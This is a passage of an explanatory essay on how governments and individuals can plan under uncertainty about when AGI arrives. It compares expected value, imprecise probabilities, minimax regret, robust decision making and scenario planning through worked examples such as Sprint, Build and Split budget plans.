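Ord thinks slow projects often clear these hurdles easily. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to help the poorest. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the impact his own donations would have had. He also points to AI governance, which was one researcher's idea when Ord first heard of it ten years ago and now employs hundreds of people. But Ord chose these examples knowing they had succeeded. Most new organisations grow far less, so a planner has to average over the failures too.

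Lost time is also not the only reason to prefer quick projects. Ord notes that few people work on AI safety now, so each of them can make more difference if AGI comes soon. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 if AGI takes more than five years and k if it arrives sooner. A slow project is worth m, but only if AGI takes more than five years. If p is the chance of arrival within five years, the slow project is better when:

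```
m  >  1  +  k × p / (1 − p)
```

| Chance of AGI within five years | Value needed if k = 1 | Value needed if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 11 |

A slow project worth ten times as much as a quick one passes three of these tests and narrowly fails the fourth. So two people who agree on how good a project is can still disagree about whether to start it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, a narrower milestone than Ord's. The interview in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* includes his reply to Ord's essay. He agrees with many of Ord's points but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival, because it is riskier and because it is easier to plan for a world that looks like today's.

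Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AGI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AGI comes early. For example, a method for monitoring AI systems, built in case AGI arrives in 2028, would give researchers a head start if it arrived in 2035 instead, but a scheme to train officials who will reach senior posts in 2036 would achieve little by 2028.

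This asymmetry seems real for technical research but weaker for politics. Ord points out that by 2035 the US will have a different president, other companies may lead the field, and AI may use different core technologies. Work tailored to the present could lose much of its value. Some of it could do harm, for instance if campaigners compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now, or lose credibility by giving warnings that sound false ten years later.

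Ord accepts most of Greenblatt's points but denies that they apply to everyone. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior policymaking job by 2035 may have no short-term option nearly as good. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AGI arrives early.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares what the same effort could achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The answer depends on the goal and on the resource:

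| Goal | Resource | Arrival date at which it achieves most |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an AI takeover | People who can start work now | Nearer two years away than ten |
| Preventing an AI takeover | Money | Nearer ten years away than two |
| Improving the future if there is no takeover | Either | More than ten years away |

Money can achieve more if AGI arrives later, because new projects cannot usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Resources would also have more time to grow. At the note's assumed rate of 10–25% a year, the historical rate for the effective altruism community, they would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 7.5 between the end of 2026 and the end of 2035.

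The note also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if the date is 2035 rather than 2027. At 50%, cutting the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case is worth as much as cutting it by 1 point in the 2035 case. Forethought calls this rough research, and the estimate rests on political guesses, such as how much influence China would have at each date and how bad that would be.

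If different people and funds suit different dates, nobody has to prepare for all of them alone. According to Wiblin, Ord recommends a portfolio in which individuals specialise while the community covers every plausible date. Ord would also *hedge* against early arrival, giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone warrants, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments hedge far too little, and he suspects that some AI safety specialists have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

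Ord illustrates the portfolio with a town beside a volcano. Some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it only plans an evacuation and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. The worst response would be for the mayor to carry on as before because some experts expect a long wait. Ord worries that ministers will similarly treat uncertainty about AGI as permission to believe whichever date they like.

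### Planning with a range of probabilities

Someone using a single probability distribution gives a 50% chance of heads for a coin they know is fair, and usually also for a bent coin they have never seen tossed, although they know much more about the fair coin. A reviewer's main objection to Tom Davidson's 8% estimate for AGI by 2036 was that averaging several calculations also discards information about how little confidence the result deserves.

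*Imprecise probability* keeps that information by using a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. The fair coin still gets 50%, while the bent coin might get the whole range from 0% to 100%. Someone could likewise put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 10–80% and decline to pick a best figure.

The difficulty comes when this person has to choose, since a plan can look excellent at 10% and terrible at 80%. A permissive rule allows any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. The philosopher Adam Elga objects in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that such a rule lets people turn down free money. Here is his pair of bets, applied to AGI:

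| | AGI by the end of 2036 | No AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Bet A makes money on average if the chance of AGI is below 60%, and bet B does if the chance is above 40%. Anyone with a single probability will therefore accept at least one of them. Someone with a range of 10–80% may refuse A, because it loses $5 on average at 80%, and then refuse B, because it loses $7.50 on average at 10%. They then end up with nothing, even though they knew both offers were coming and that taking both would guarantee $5.

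A ministry could make the same mistake with AGI. It could reject fast measures because AGI may be decades away, then reject slow ones because AGI may arrive before they take effect. Each refusal makes sense under some probability in the range, but together they leave the ministry unprepared for any date.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga's conditions for rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make sensible sequences of decisions. One way is to compare whole plans. Taking both bets beats refusing both at every probability in the range, so a person who looks ahead can rule out refusing both. Elga had considered this kind of answer and objected that it makes the choice about bet B depend on bet A, which is over by then and no longer affects the money at stake.

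That result is more awkward for a theory of rationality than for a government. A finance ministry can set its AGI budget as one package and check that no other package is better at every probability. Separate departments that decide one measure at a time are more likely to end up with a combination that some other package beats at every probability.

Davidson's reviewer preferred a rule that also considers how well the evidence supports each probability. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung developed this rule, *minimax weighted expected regret*, in a 2015 paper. A plan's *regret* is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved in the same circumstances. For each probability estimate, the rule multiplies the plan's expected regret by a weight that reflects how well the evidence supports that estimate. It then chooses the plan whose largest weighted regret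 is smallest.

Davidson answered with an example about whether to invest in AI safety research:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that, of five equally weighted models, one gives a 100% probability that AGI is near and the other four give a 100% probability that it is far away. The average probability that AGI is near is 20%, so investing has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 1 for not investing. But the largest regret from investing is 1, if AGI is far away, while the largest regret from not investing is 2, if AGI is near. Investing is therefore the better choice under the regret rule.

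Evidence can change this advice. If AI progress slows and the weight of the "near" model falls below half that of the others, the weighted regret from not investing drops below 1 and the rule switches to not investing. As one model comes to dominate, the rule's advice approaches that of expected value. The number of models that agree makes no difference. With 100 equally weighted models, 99 in which AGI is far away and one in which it is near, the rule would still recommend investing. That may be sensible if the 99 are all copies of one another, but it is hard to defend if they are independent.

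Davidson accepted that averaging the models makes sense only for people who want to maximise expected value. He started with the simplest analysis because his report did not list the possible actions and their value at each arrival date, which are needed to compare decision rules.

### Planning without probabilities

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainties they cannot. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A business decision is often too unusual to belong to a group of similar cases. Knight observed that business people estimate their chances anyway, and judge how good their estimates are.

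In a 1937 article, *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes listed things that have no calculable probability. They include the obsolescence of a new invention, which is close to the question of when AI will make human work obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote, but he added that the need to act makes people behave as if they had done the calculation.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to the risk that AI destroys humanity. They consider three possible grounds for a probability: past cases, such as the accidents an insurer counts; theory, such as the physics an astronomer uses to calculate an asteroid's path; and personal judgement. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no comparable theory for predicting it, so only judgement is left, and nobody can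 test a forecaster's skill on an event that has never happened. They also think a government that restricts citizens' freedom owes them a better justification than numbers that reasonable people can reject.

Most of this also applies to AGI's arrival date, which likewise lacks past cases and an agreed theory. The difficulty of checking tiny probabilities applies less. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% loses almost no points when the event fails to happen, so a good record is weak evidence that a forecaster's tiny probabilities are accurate. Forecasts of AGI's date mostly involve chances between 10% and 90%, and errors of the same size in related forecasts, such as those of next year's benchmark scores, soon become visible.

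Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, disputes the conclusion in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities for long-run, unique or rare events are useful in general and can help policymakers. If such probabilities are unreliable, that also weakens the case against prevention, because nobody can be confident that the cost of preventing a catastrophe outweighs the benefit without knowing how likely the catastrophe is.

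Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, took a similar view in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin. He thinks many measures against catastrophic risks also make AI products more reliable and reduce present harms, so governments can adopt them without assuming one particular future. This reasoning applies only to measures with such side benefits. A treaty to delay superintelligence, for example, would have large downsides if the danger did not exist.

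*Robust decision making* is a more systematic way to look for plans that do well in many futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out for RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts begin with a plan instead of a forecast. They test it by computer in hundreds or thousands of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Then they change the plan to guard against those conditions and test it again. They end up with a few plans to choose from, each with known weaknesses.

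Lempert and David Groves used the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's existing plan did badly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could watch for these conditions and prepare extra measures without first agreeing on how likely the conditions were.

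Planners for AGI would find this harder. The water agency had a good model of its own supplies, so it could calculate how much water each plan would deliver in a dry future. No model can calculate how much good an AI safety institute would do if AGI arrived in 2029, so planners who left out the probabilities would still have to guess at the effects of their plans.

### Three plans compared

Suppose a government has a fixed budget for AGI and can choose one of three plans. *Sprint* pays only for measures that work within a year or two, such as monitoring today's AI systems. *Build* pays only for slow work, such as training officials and negotiating treaties. *Split* pays for some of each. The table gives each plan an invented score for how much good it does:

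| Plan | Early: by the end of 2031 | Middle: 2032–2046 | Late: after 2046 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Build | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| Split | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Split scores more than halfway between the other two because the first money spent on each kind of work does the most good.

The forecaster with the 2038 median gives early arrival a 20% probability, middle arrival 50% and late arrival 30%. Calculating the largest regret doesn't require these probabilities. For Build, it is 60, because Sprint would have scored 60 points more if AGI came early.

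| Plan | Expected value | Largest regret | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 33 | 70 | 20 |
| Build | **67** | 60 | 0 |
| Split | 56 | **30** | **40** |

Build has the highest expected value, even though it achieves nothing in one future out of five. *Minimax regret*, which picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, selects Split. A planner who wanted a robust strategy and counted 40 points as acceptable would also choose Split because, although it is not the best plan for any date, it is the only one that scores at least 40 at every date.

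Ord argues against letting regret guide such choices. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines finishing a book just as transformative AI arrives. He would feel terrible, but he thinks writing it could still have been the right decision. He says no textbook on rationality tells people to avoid the chance of feeling like "a chump".

Decision theory textbooks cover minimax regret, but the formal rule differs from the feeling Ord describes because it also counts the regret of someone who gives up a book and then finds there was plenty of time. Suppose the book is worth 10 if AGI takes more than five years and nothing otherwise, while a quick project is worth 1 whenever AGI arrives. The largest possible regret is 1 for writing the book and 9 for doing the quick project, so the formal rule favors writing the book, as Ord does.

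His objection is stronger when early work is especially valuable. If the quick project is worth 10 when AGI comes early, the largest regret from writing the book rises to 10, and the regret rule now selects the quick project. Yet at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the book has an expected value of 8 and the quick project only 2.8. The rule would still select the quick project if the chance of early arrival were one in a million, as long as early arrival stayed on the list of scenarios.

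Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change which plan minimax regret selects. For example, a fourth plan, *Crash*, that scores 115 if AGI comes early and 0 otherwise would increase every other plan's regret in the early case. The largest regrets would then be 70 for Sprint, 115 for Build, 75 for Split and 90 for Crash. Minimax regret would select Sprint instead of Split, although the scores of both are unchanged. Build would still have the highest expected value, since Crash averages only 23.

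Expected value has the opposite weakness, because it depends on probabilities that the planner may not trust. But a planner can work out how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. If the ratio of middle to late arrival stays the same, the best plan is:

| Chance of early arrival | Plan with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 37% | Build |
| 37–63% | Split |
| Above 63% | Sprint |

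Ord's 20% and a colleague's 30% lead to the same plan, so a government has no reason to settle that disagreement before acting. Ord's disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo does matter, because Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gives roughly 54% by the end of 2031, for a slightly different milestone, and supports Split instead. An analyst using robust decision making can finish in the same way, by asking how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be for a safer plan to be worth its cost.

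### Scenarios and the probabilities behind them

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2026, recommend using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of preparing for one date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001 even if they think such events are unlikely. They look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, especially ones nobody has prepared for.

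The review sorts policies by how much they depend on the date. Technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs mainly if it is far away. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, without waiting for companies to deploy it widely. Governments could base help for workers on measured job losses, but they would need years beforehand to prepare the programmes.

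The review also examines the common argument that governments should assume an early date because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If AGI comes late, early spending on testing and expertise will still have been useful. But premature regulation can protect large companies from competitors and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. The review warns that, taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any amount of precaution.

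A Bayesian, who holds that rational people should express uncertainty as probabilities, can reply that scenario planning already involves them. Calling a scenario "plausible" means that its chance is above some unstated level. In the table of three plans, removing the early scenario reduces Build's largest regret to zero and makes it clearly the best plan, so whoever lists the scenarios may determine which plan is chosen. The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that, under broad conditions, if no other plan or mixture of plans does better in every scenario, then a plan is the best one for some set of probabilities. A government that chooses Split because it is robust acts as if early arrival had a chance of about 37–63%, even if no one has stated that probability.

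Choosing a plan does depend on probabilities, as the reply says, but planners don't need a full probability curve. To choose Build over Split, they need only be confident that the chance of early arrival is below 37%, and people who disagree about the median date may still agree on that. A sensible compromise is to plan with scenarios and then state the probabilities at which the chosen plan would stop being the best, so that critics can judge whether those probabilities are credible.

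Probabilities also determine whether a trigger for changing the plan is useful. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider later dates if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Suppose that one of these signs would appear by the end of 2028 in 80% of futures with early arrival and in 20% of the others. For a planner who starts with a 20% chance of early arrival, seeing the sign raises it to 50%:

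```
0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2)  =  0.50
```

If the sign appears and the scores in the table still hold, the planner should switch from Build to Split. If it doesn't appear, the chance falls to about 6% and Build remains the best plan. Even a striking sign would not change the chance if it were equally common in both kinds of future.

The review advises against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in advance. The warning is fair, but a trigger that leads only to a discussion is easy to ignore. Governments could decide beforehand who must review the plan after a trigger and how soon, and leave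 the response itself open.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell when AI has reached a trigger. AI companies have the best data on how much of their research AI does, and they can keep it private, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report showed. Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure this automation in a standard way, so that they could share the results with regulators if necessary. They also think yearly reviews are too slow if AGI could arrive in the late 2020s. If AGI arrives on the earliest forecast dates, much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready, so they would start now with whatever governments can finish quickly.
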